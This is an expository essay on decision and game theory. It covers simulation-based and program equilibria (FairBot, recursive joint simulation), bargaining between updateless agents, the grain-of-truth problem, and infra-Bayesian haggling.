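Suppose the two players in a single prisoner's dilemma think in stages, and each would cooperate without any thought. At each further stage, each player works out what the other would do with one stage fewer and copies it. Both then cooperate, however long they think. If they instead chose the best reply at each stage, they would defect from the first stage onwards, because defecting is better whatever the other does. The real choice comes after all the imagined ones and nobody reacts to it, so the player is in the same position as someone in a round known to be the last.

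Demski presents logical time as an aid to intuition and asks readers not to take it too seriously. One commenter asked why players couldn't learn to play the single game by playing it repeatedly with no memory of earlier games, which would rule out strategies like tit for tat. Demski replied that an agent without memory can't learn. If the learning method keeps a record of earlier games but the agent doesn't, those games can still affect how the agent plays. In chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, a learning method could test whether going straight teaches the other driver to swerve, so the players would still be using the repetition.

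Demski takes a similar worry from *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006), which argues that research on learning among several agents mixes distinct aims. Much of that research uses repeated play to find strategies for a single game. But players who actually meet repeatedly can take advantage of the repetition, and each player teaches the other through its moves as well as earning points. Demski adds that repeating the whole series doesn't help, because that only makes a longer series.

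Another commenter objected that two agents may have no incentive to imagine the same series of games, and may not be able to. Tit for tat needs a shared record of past moves, which players get automatically when they actually play the games.

### Newcomb's problem unrolled

A similar argument turns Newcomb's problem into a series. In the single problem, the prediction depends on the choice and the agent's winnings depend on both, which looks like a loop. The loop disappears if the predictor instead copies the agent's previous choice and the agent is assumed to choose the same way every time. This is the record-based predictor described earlier, but the agent has only two policies to compare, and always taking one box earns far more than always taking both. On this argument, the agent should therefore take one box in the single problem too.

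The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the agent makes the same choice in every round. If its choice could vary, the agent would do best to take both boxes in a known last round. A two-boxer will say that the single problem is like that last round, since the prediction has already been made.

The argument is better if the predictor works by simulating the agent and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is the simulation and cares only about real money. Taking one box adds an expected $500,000 by affecting the prediction and gives up an expected $500 from the open box, so CDT recommends it. The cases in earlier sections mostly set this possibility aside, but it can also supply the missing reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

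### Watching a simulation first

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies players who watch a simulation of themselves before they choose. A single simulation doesn't lead them to cooperate. Once they have watched it, they know that they are real and that their choices can't affect each other, so they defect. The simulated players' moves therefore make no difference to anyone.

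Their solution is to include the simulating device in the simulation. Before the two players choose, the device tries to simulate both of them facing the same game with the same device. The simulation runs with probability p. Otherwise, it fails to start and the players must choose immediately. The simulated players are in the same position, so their device may run a further simulation, and so on until one fails to start. Players at each level see the results of all the simulations below them before they choose. Only the real players' moves earn points.

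Suppose two simulations run and the third fails to start:

| Players | What they see before choosing | Corresponding round |
|---|---|---|
| In the inner simulation | Nothing | 1 |
| In the outer simulation | One result | 2 |
| Real | Two results | 3, the only one that pays |

The innermost players choose first and the real players last, so the game has the same sequence of moves as a repeated game in which only the final round determines the payoffs. No player knows whether the current round is the final one.

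Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to the indefinitely repeated game with δ = p, meaning that any pair of strategies gives the players the same expected payoffs in both, once the repeated game's total is multiplied by 1 − p to turn it into an average per round. In the repeated game, the players reach round k with probability pᵏ⁻¹, so that round has a weight of pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p) in the average. This weight equals the probability that round k is the real one in the simulation game. The two games therefore have the same Nash equilibria.

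Now let both players use grim trigger, cooperating unless they see a defection in one of the simulations. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3. A player whose policy is to defect at every level gets 5 if no simulation runs and 1 otherwise. Cooperating is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p

which gives p ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for δ in the repeated game. If simulations fail to start 1% of the time, p is 0.99 and the defector expects only 1.04.

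The calculation gives the same result for a player in the middle of the game that has seen only cooperation. It is real with probability 0.01, in which case defecting gains 2 points. It is simulated with probability 0.99, in which case defecting leads the players above it to defect, and the real player gets 1 point instead of 3. The expected change from defecting is 0.02 − 1.98 = −1.96, which is the difference between 1.04 and 3.

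A CDT agent can follow this reasoning, because a simulated player's move affects what the real players see. EDT and UDT agents reach the same conclusion against a player known to use grim trigger. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with cooperation between similar players, which usually requires agreeing with one-boxers about Newcomb's problem. Two CDT copies that would defect in an ordinary single game can cooperate here because the simulation gives them a causal reason to, whereas UDT copies would cooperate without it.

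Cooperation requires that the number of simulations have no known limit. Suppose each of up to three simulations starts with probability 0.8, and the device never runs a fourth. This is equivalent to a four-round game with weights 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. Players who have seen three simulations know they are real, so they defect, and by backward induction everyone else does too.

### What the players must not be able to tell

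The equivalence requires that players can't distinguish a simulation from the real game, and that simulated players care only about the real game's result. If they cared about the points in their own simulation instead, a CDT agent would defect.

Kovarik and colleagues consider whether such simulations are possible. They argue that a computer program receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, which could be identical in a simulation and in reality. This is their reply to the objection that a simulated mind can't be conscious, and that an agent could therefore tell that it was real. They are more concerned about practical difficulties. In their example, Alice and Bb each authorise Cecile, whom both trust, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each gives her a program that reads the amounts donated in earlier simulations and returns a new amount. If Cecile's computer is secure, neither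 program can distinguish the run that decides the real donation from the others. But if the programs had to log in to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts to pay, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

The calculation from the middle of the game also depends on how a player forms beliefs about which level it is on. Rival methods for forming such beliefs give different answers in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, but here most of them give a probability of 1 − p that the player is real. This is because a player who is about to move knows how many simulations it has seen, and only one level has that many below it.

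One method gives a different answer, but it also gives strange results in ordinary repeated games. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a game lasts one round or two. The method splits the probability of the two-round game equally between its rounds, so a player who knows it is round one assigns a probability of only 1/3 to a second round. Kovarik and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is unnatural. Their theorem about payoffs doesn't depend on which method is right, because it compares whole strategies from the start, as UDT does.

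### FairBot as grim trigger

Other authors drop the device and make the players themselves transparent. In a program game, each player submits a program that chooses for it, and each program can read the other's source code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld notes that one extra space in one program's code makes two such programs defect against each other.

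FairBot is less fragile. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It comes from a paper that LaVictoire announced on behalf of six authors in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, after a workshop in 2013. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, rather than searching forever for a proof about the other, because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. FairBot's code guarantees that this is true if it is provable, so by the theorem it is provable, and both cooperate.

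Demski has suggested reading FairBot as grim trigger. Logicians can work out what programs like FairBot do in stages, treating "it is provable that the other cooperates" as true at a stage if the other has cooperated at every earlier stage. The program's actual move is the one it settles on. The first stage has no earlier ones, so the condition holds automatically and FairBot cooperates. It keeps cooperating until the other program defects. After that the condition can never hold again, so FairBot defects at every later stage.

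The table gives FairBot's move first and the other program's second, with C for cooperating and D for defecting. The last opponent is a suspicious program, which defects if it can prove that its own opponent will defect and otherwise cooperates.

| FairBot's opponent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| A program that always defects | C, D | D, D | D, D |
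| The suspicious program | C, D | D, C | D, C |

The suspicious program defects at stage one because its own condition also holds automatically there. FairBot then defects at every later stage, though the other program cooperates from stage two onwards, so FairBot ends up with 5 and its opponent with 0. Two suspicious programs would defect at every stage. Oesterheld makes the same point in terms of proofs: the outcome depends on which move the programs try to prove first, and the logic does not favour the move that is better for the players.

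The comparison with grim trigger is exact for the order of moves but not for the payoffs, because the early stages are steps in a calculation and earn nothing. If a program cooperated for a hundred stages and then defected for good, FairBot would also settle on defecting. An opponent gets at most 3 if it settles on cooperating and 1 if it settles on defecting. There is no early round in which a defector can profit, so no condition on patience like δ ≥ 1/2 is needed.

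FairBot as described can search through proofs of any length. According to Oesterheld, Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a similar result holds for programs that check only proofs up to a fixed length, if the limit is high enough. Proving anything about a large neural network may still be impossible in practice.

### Programs that simulate each other

Simulating an opponent's program is often easier than proving something about it, but two programs that always simulated each other would never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs play each other, both cooperate, and the chain of simulations averages 1/ε runs, or 100 when ε is 0.01.

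The program resembles tit for tat, with the outright cooperation as its first move and the simulation as the previous round. The resemblance extends to the numbers. Suppose the opponent submits a program that defects with probability q. Oesterheld's program then defects with probability (1 − ε)q, and with the usual payoffs the opponent expects

3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q²

If ε is at most 1/3, any amount of defection lowers this total, so the opponent should always cooperate. The simulations then continue with probability at least 2/3, the threshold at which cooperating becomes the best reply to tit for tat. An opponent that always defects gets 1 + 4ε, which at ε = 0.01 is the same 1.04 as before.

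Oesterheld proves that other strategies for repeated games can become programs in this way, and that the programs inherit their properties. But the strategies can use only the opponent's last move, which rules out grim trigger. With a third player, each program has two others to simulate, so the simulations multiply. If ε is 0.01, the chance that they ever finish is only about 1%.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves both problems with shared random numbers. Each program uses them to determine how many earlier rounds there are, then simulates all the programs at each of those rounds. It passes on the random numbers so that the simulated programs stop sooner. Each program can therefore respond to the whole history. The expected payoffs match those of a slightly modified repeated game with δ = 1 − ε, and a folk theorem follows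 for any number of players.

Without shared random numbers, the match can fail. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. In an ordinary repeated game, patient pirates could sustain cooperation by threatening to hire lawyers.

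Now suppose the first pirate's program defects on three quarters of its random draws. The others' simulations reveal this no more than three quarters of the time. Because each program draws its own random numbers, the other two often fail to hire lawyers together, or do so when the first pirate has cooperated. Whether they punish with lawyers or by defecting, the first pirate expects at least 10.65 gold pieces, more than the 10 from cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that, subject to a mild condition about programs finishing, no programs that use each other's code only to run simulations can keep all three pirates cooperating without shared randomness.

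### The other equilibria

These theorems establish that adding simulation in the right way produces the payoffs of repeated play. Demski's broader claim, that thinking about an opponent always has this effect, remains an analogy. The results don't show that the ordinary single prisoner's dilemma is a repeated game, because Kovarik and colleagues' players have a device that most players lack, and programs that read each other's code are playing a different game from people who can't.

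Where the equivalence holds, the single game has the repeated game's other equilibria as well as mutual cooperation. Two players can watch a long series of simulations in which everyone defects, and then defect themselves. They can also settle on an unfair arrangement, such as one Kovarik and colleagues mention in which a player must accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Suppose p is 0.99, both players cooperate the rest of the time, and any departure leads to permanent defection. The real players are then in an unfair round about 10.5% of the time, and the expected payoff is 3.21 for the exploiter and 2.69 for the victim. The victim still does better by complying, because its expected payoff from refusing would be about 1.

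Kovarik and colleagues think harmful equilibria would be rare in practice, because using the device requires everyone's consent and nobody would agree if they expected to lose from it. Requiring consent is a reasonable safeguard against results worse than the ordinary game, but it wouldn't protect the victim here, who gets only 1 without the device and so has good reason to agree.

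## Two updateless players with conflicting interests

A player that can commit itself has a reason to demand an unfair arrangement if its partner will accept it because refusing would be worse. Suppose two UDT agents, A and B, play an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ close to 1. They are not copies, and each cares only about its own points. A considers a policy of cooperating in the first two rounds of every three and defecting in the third, as long as B cooperates in all of them. If B ever defects, A will defect forever.

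If B accepts, A averages (3 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3.67 points a round and B averages (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2. Any defection would leave B with about 1 a round in the long run, so accepting is its best reply. But B can make the same demand. Both then cooperate for two rounds, defect in the third and never cooperate again, which also gives them about 1 each. Let "accept" mean cooperating with any partner that defects no more than every third round. The long-run averages, with A's first, are:

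| | B accepts | B demands |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 3, 3 | 2, 3.67 |
| A demands | 3.67, 2 | 1, 1 |

The underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma, but the choice between these two policies is a game of chicken. Each agent does best to demand if the other will accept, and to accept if the other will demand.

Under UDT, A chooses the policy with the highest expected utility by its prior, so its choice depends on the prior probability a that B accepts. Demanding has an expected utility of 3.67a + (1 − a), and accepting has 3a + 2(1 − a), so A should demand if a is above 60%. B's choice likewise depends on its prior about A. If both start at 70%, each demands, expecting about 2.87, and gets 1. If both start at 50%, both accept and get 3. The agents apply UDT correctly in both cases, but the pair that considers acceptance less likely does better.

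Exact copies wouldn't have this problem, because both would follow the same policy, and accepting would yield 3, compared with 1 for demanding. A also wouldn't have it against a CDT agent that could read A's policy, because A would demand and get 3.67, much as the updateless chain store deterred its rivals.

### Choosing before looking

Demski has argued that UDT provides no conceptual tools for games like this one. He grants that a UDT agent has an advantage over agents that update, since they take its policy as given and respond as well as they can. Two UDT agents, however, in effect choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's policy. Agents that follow other theories may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can draw on experience of how similar games have gone. A UDT agent sets its experience aside when it chooses its policy, so it has little basis for working out which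 equilibrium it is in.

Demski also describes a race to commit. A policy can influence another agent's choice only if that agent takes it into account, so each agent has a reason to settle its policy first, in logical time if not in clock time. Choosing a whole policy takes more thought than choosing an act, but hurrying to commit first leaves less time for it. Demski calls the result a race to make "the most uninformed decision". In the example, if A commits to the demand without considering B, it gets 3.67 as long as B is still deliberating and notices the commitment. If B has committed just as hastily, both get 1.

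A single agent can coordinate with its later selves because they all share its prior. Two agents may have no prior in common, and Demski sees no reason they should arrive at one by ignoring what they have learned. He still thinks it sensible to be updateless about ordinary facts, such as how a coin landed. He tentatively suggests that agents should learn to behave updatelessly where it helps, instead of starting with a fixed prior and never revising it.

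### Whether a policy can wait and see

One reply to Demski was that no player can be best at every game with several players, because the best choice depends on who else is playing. Kosoy has made the same point with the example of a rock in the road, which "wins" at chicken because any sensible driver swerves for it. In the demand game, an agent that always demands gets 3.67 against a sensible opponent, whereas a sensible agent gets 3 against a copy of itself. Always demanding still isn't a good policy, because two agents that do it get 1 each.

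Demski agreed that no policy works against every opponent, but pointed out that no policy works in every possible world for a single agent either. Such an agent can still use decision theory to find the best policy given its uncertainty. He finds nothing as satisfying in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player responds to policies that it somehow already knows, which is odd when there are several equilibria and nothing specifies which one the players are in.

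A second reply is that a policy can include waiting and learning, as Demski himself acknowledges. In a repeated game, a UDT agent can plan to make the demand, watch what B does and give way if B refuses. So it can learn which equilibrium it is in, though it has to choose its method of learning in advance.

Waiting doesn't remove the conflict, though. An agent is flexible if it demands at first but gives way when it meets resistance, and firm if it never gives way but will resume its pattern once the other agent gives way. Two flexible agents end up cooperating equally and get 3 each. When a flexible agent faces a firm one, the flexible agent gets 2 and the firm one gets 3.67. Two firm agents get 1 each. These are the payoffs in the table above, so the agents are playing chicken again, this time over whether to be flexible.

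They can also play this game over how long to hold out. Suppose both have demanded and neither has given way. If A gives way, it gets 2 this round and 2 in every later round, or 3 in every later round if B also gives way this round. If A holds out, it gets 1 this round and 3.67 in every later round if B gives way. At δ = 0.9, holding out for one more round is worthwhile if B has more than a 1 in 6 chance of giving way in that round. At δ = 0.99, a chance of 1 in 66 is enough. The patience that makes cooperation possible in repeated games therefore also makes holding out more tempting.

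### Reaching an equilibrium and selecting one

UDT helps players coordinate in any game where they all have the same utility function. A LessWrong contributor pointed out that everyone following UDT is a Nash equilibrium in such games, and that it gives the players the highest expected utility they could get. Two examples from the discussion show two different kinds of difficulty.

In one game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2. They win $100 each if both press 1, $200 each if both press 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both pressing 1 and both pressing 2 are equilibria, so they have to select one. In another game, an experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. They win $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other player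 does, so both obeying is the only equilibrium. But a UDT 1.0 agent that relies on proofs may fail to reach it. If told to press button 1, the agent looks for a proof of what happens when every player with that instruction obeys. This doesn't determine the payoff, because the other player may have a different instruction. UDT 1.1 avoids the problem by evaluating the policy of obeying whichever instruction it receives.

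Demski replied that UDT 1.1 also selects equilibria, since the best policy for players with shared goals is one of several equilibria. That is true of the first example, where both players prefer $200. In the demand game, A prefers one unequal equilibrium and B prefers the other, so no policy is best for both. The game also has a mixed equilibrium in which each player accepts 60% of the time, but it gives each only 2.6 on average.

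Equal cooperation isn't an equilibrium if the agents can only accept or demand, because each would gain by demanding. It becomes one if they can also play grim trigger, which cooperates with a full cooperator but refuses the demand. If both use it, each gets 3, and an agent that switched to demanding would get only 1. UDT agents can reach this equilibrium if each agent's prior favours it. If A thinks B will either accept or use grim trigger, A must give grim trigger a probability of at least 25% to prefer accepting to demanding. UDT leaves open where this probability should come from. The contributor who gave the button examples doubted that game theory would ever reduce to decision theory, and thought the prisoner's dilemma was outside what decision theory could solve.

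### Making demands less dangerous

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to discourage unfair demands without always refusing them. B accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that A would have done better to make a fair one. If B accepts with probability p and otherwise defects forever, A averages 3.67p + (1 − p) from an unfair demand, which is less than the 3 it would get from a fair offer when p is below 75%. B then averages almost 1.75 against an agent that makes the demand anyway, compared with 1 for always refusing and 2 for always accepting. If A can foresee B's rule, it has no reason to make an unfair demand. The rule also limits the damage when two agents sincerely disagree about what is fair, since they still reach a deal some of the time.

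*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* reports a guarantee that does not require the players to agree on a fair division. It applies to agents that can see each other's strategies. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. If each agent chooses the strategy that is best by its own beliefs, they avoid any outcome that is worse for all of them than every Pareto-efficient one. If the demand game offered only the payoffs in the table, this would rule out permanent mutual defection, which gives each player 1, because every efficient outcome would give each player at least 2. The guarantee is much weaker in the full repeated game, where one efficient outcome has a player always cooperating with a defector and getting 0, so it does not exclude mutual defection.

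Commitments can also be conditional. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes earlier proposals in which each player commits to cooperating if the other does too, which makes mutual cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma. It also notes the practical drawback that players must reveal their commitment strategies or source code. Conditional commitments don't determine how the players share the gains, since A can commit to cooperating only if B accepts the every-third-round pattern.

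Repetition may help here, because a concession can set a precedent. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies two players who divide one unit of a good every period. Each player either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a share of at least half. If their commitments are incompatible, neither gets any of the good that period. If both stay flexible, they divide it as they did in the most recent period without a conflict.

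In a one-period game, neither player commits to less than the whole unit. A player gains nothing by paying to commit to a share no larger than the one they would get anyway. Once both players know that neither will do this, a modest demand is worse than mixing between staying flexible and demanding everything. When each period's division becomes the default for the next, a player loses more by giving in. Pei proves that there are then equilibria in which very patient players with very small commitment costs both demand exactly half in almost every period. These equilibria don't rely on threats of wasteful punishment, which the players might be tempted to call off. The proof shows that fair equilibria exist, but it doesn't explain how two players would come to choose one, and the same model has equilibria with a great deal of conflict after one player has secured the whole unit.

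### A few causal agents among many updateless ones

Wei Dai has raised a different problem for UDT, in which the agents that don't coordinate do best. Suppose a large population is 90% UDT agents and 10% CDT agents. Each agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a random opponent, without knowing the opponent's type. The CDT agents defect. If the UDT agents' choices are correlated, cooperating gives each of them 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, more than the 1 they would get if they all defected. A CDT agent then averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

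UDT agents cooperate as long as they make up more than a third of the population, and when they cooperate, CDT agents earn more than they do. If successful agents multiplied, the UDT share would shrink towards one third, at which point everyone would defect. Dai worries that a CDT agent in this population would not want to become more like a UDT agent. That conflicts with one of the main arguments for UDT, which is that agents with other theories would choose to adopt something like it if they could.

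One commenter replied that any small group that coordinates can exploit a large group that can't recognise the small group's members. Dai answered that the effect disappears if the numbers are reversed, because with a few UDT agents among many CDT agents, everyone defects and the minority gains nothing. Another commenter attributed the CDT agents' advantage to being mistaken for correlated players, much as a cheat profits from being mistaken for an honest player. That seems fair, but Dai's CDT agents don't have to deceive anyone, since everyone knows what share of the population they make up.

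The result changes when agents can see past play. If each pair stays together with δ = 0.9 and the UDT agents cooperate until their partner defects, a CDT agent that always defects gets 14 with a UDT partner and 10 with another defector, or 13.6 on average. It would get 30 by cooperating with a UDT partner, so it has an ordinary causal reason to cooperate. If all the CDT agents cooperate, everyone gets 30 and the CDT agents lose their advantage.

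A known last round restores some of the CDT agents' advantage. Over ten rounds, they can cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth, while the UDT agents cooperate throughout with any partner that has not defected. The CDT agents then average 31.6 points and the UDT agents 29.7. The gap of 1.9 points is the same as in the single game, but it arises once in ten rounds instead of in every round. Records would have a similar effect among players who change partners, as long as new partners can see them. Players can't tell from the records who will defect in the last round, because both kinds of agent cooperate until then.

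### Why players may never learn an equilibrium

In an infinitely repeated game, two players who see each other's moves can learn how the other plays. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who each start with a prior over the other's policies, update it after every round and play the best reply. They proved in 1993 that the players' play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium if each prior gives some positive probability to the policy the other player is actually using. They called this small probability a grain of truth.

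*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) retells a simple case where the condition holds. Players A and B in a repeated prisoner's dilemma each believe that the other uses some version of grim trigger, which cooperates until a certain round or until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. If A expects B to stop cooperating in round 20, A's best reply may be to stop in round 19, which is also a version of grim trigger. So each player's best reply is among the policies that the other thought possible.

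This result depends on the players considering so few policies. Suppose B holds these beliefs but A demands to defect every third round. When A defects in round three, B concludes that cooperation is over and defects forever. B would have been better off accepting the demand, but its prior didn't include A's policy. Widening B's prior would help with this opponent, but B's best reply to the wider prior might be a more complicated policy, which A's prior would then have to include.

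Choosing priors carefully cannot always solve this difficulty, known as the grain-of-truth problem. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that in a large class of repeated games no beliefs can satisfy three conditions at once: that players can learn the policies they consider possible, that their own best replies are among those policies, and that the policies are sufficiently diverse. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, requires only that players can learn the policies that would be optimal to play, and finds that this weaker requirement can be met in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

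Wyeth and colleagues go further by giving all the players access to the same "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. A program might ask the oracle which of two acts it is more likely to choose and then do the other. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so that the program chooses each act half the time. With such an oracle, players can have priors that cover every computable policy as well as the best replies to those priors. If they know the rules of the repeated game, their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. A related learning method, in which players act on hypotheses drawn at random from their current beliefs, gives a similar result even when they don't know the rules.

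No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, although a program can approximate one ever more closely without determining how close it is. The players must also share the same oracle. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* objects that the choice among an enormous range of possible oracles is arbitrary, so part of the coordination has happened before play begins. Convergence also does not guarantee a good outcome, since permanent mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium too.

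These results matter for UDT because updateless and updating agents do equally well against an opponent that sees only their past moves. A UDT agent that plans to learn from such an opponent therefore needs a grain of truth in its prior as much as a Bayesian learner does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a related approach in which agents predict their own actions along with everything else. It defines new kinds of equilibrium that account for similarities between the players and allow cooperation that no Nash equilibrium would support. This should help near-copies more than A and B, who have little in common.

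### Infra-Bayesian haggling

Kosoy hopes that infra-Bayesian agents can avoid the grain-of-truth problem, because their hypotheses can describe part of another player's behaviour and leave the rest open. These agents can easily secure the payoff that a player can guarantee itself, which is 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma. Kosoy calls this result disappointing because, by the folk theorem, it is compatible with almost any equilibrium. She has made the stronger claim that a method called haggling leads two players to Pareto-efficient outcomes, but she attached several conditions and said she hadn't written out a full proof.

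In the method that *Infra-Bayesian haggling* describes, each agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses about the other. It adopts one of the hypotheses that would allow it the highest payoff, and plays the best policy for that hypothesis until the other player's behaviour contradicts it. It then moves to the remaining hypothesis with the highest payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents start with the hypothesis that the other always cooperates, which would let them get 5 a round by defecting, so both defect. This contradicts both agents' hypotheses, so they move to ones with a slightly lower payoff, and so on.

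If A and B lower their demands at the same rate, both can be satisfied when their demands reach 3, and they may settle into mutual cooperation. If B lowers its demand 2.25 times as fast as A, B's demand reaches 2 when A's reaches 3.67, and they can settle on the every-third-round arrangement. So haggling can select an equilibrium, and the agent that compromises more slowly gets more.

Even if their demands are compatible, the agents also have to start cooperating at the same time. The proposal relies on hypotheses that work like passwords, of the form "if I play this sequence of moves, the other player will settle into that pattern". Agents with enough passwords of different lengths should eventually finish one at the same moment. But an agent may use up its useful hypotheses before that happens and fall back on the hypothesis that anything is possible, which leads it to defect forever.

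*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves that if one of a single agent's hypotheses is true of its opponent, the agent's average payoff approaches at least the payoff guaranteed under that hypothesis as the agent becomes more patient. A second result extends this to an infinite class of hypotheses by letting the agent consider more of them as it becomes more patient. It remains a conjecture that two haggling agents will reach an efficient outcome, or else one of them will get only what it could guarantee itself. In a later review, Kosoy, who supervised the work, called the argument for convergence informal and said that there wasn't yet even a rigorous conjecture. *fixed points in mortal population games* also treats the advantage of infra-Bayesian agents over Bayesian ones in repeated games as a hypothesis to test.

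The proofs also assume that the agent can always recover from a failed experiment, which rules out opponents that play grim trigger. An agent that opens by defecting, as a haggler does in the prisoner's dilemma, would get 1 a round forever against a grim-trigger player that would otherwise have given it 3. With three or more players, two of them may settle on a bargain that leaves everyone worse off than necessary.

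Even if the conjecture is true, the agents' priors determine how quickly each lowers its demands, and therefore who gets more. Kosoy thinks this is unavoidable, since no prior is best against every opponent. Wei Dai replied that he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary. Kosoy also considered agents that learn how stubbornly to haggle, and concluded that their choice would resemble a game of chicken.
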